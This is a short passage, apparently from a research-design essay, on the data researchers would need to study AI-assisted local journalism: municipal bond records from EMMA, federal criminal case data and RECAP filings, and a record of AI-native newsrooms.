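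One source of data on borrowing costs is the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which regulates the firms that trade municipal bonds and runs a public website, Electronic Municipal Market Access (EMMA). Gao and colleagues used EMMA to separate local governments from states, and got the prices and yields of individual trades from the same regulator. They took offering yields from a commercial database.

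The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, publishes data listing each criminal defendant's five most serious charges, the filing date and the court district. A trial of AI-assisted reporting would also require the town where the crime took place, which the charging documents often give. Matherly and Greenwood found these documents for only about 1% of their cases in RECAP, a free archive of court filings, so researchers would probably have to get most of the rest from the courts.

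Researchers lack a reliable record of the outlets. Jindex.ai lists about 30 AI-native newsrooms, far fewer than are now opening. Researchers would need to know when each outlet launched, who edited it, whether it employed a reporter and when it closed. They would have to start saving copies of the sites now, because an outlet that shuts in 2027 may leave no trace by 2029.
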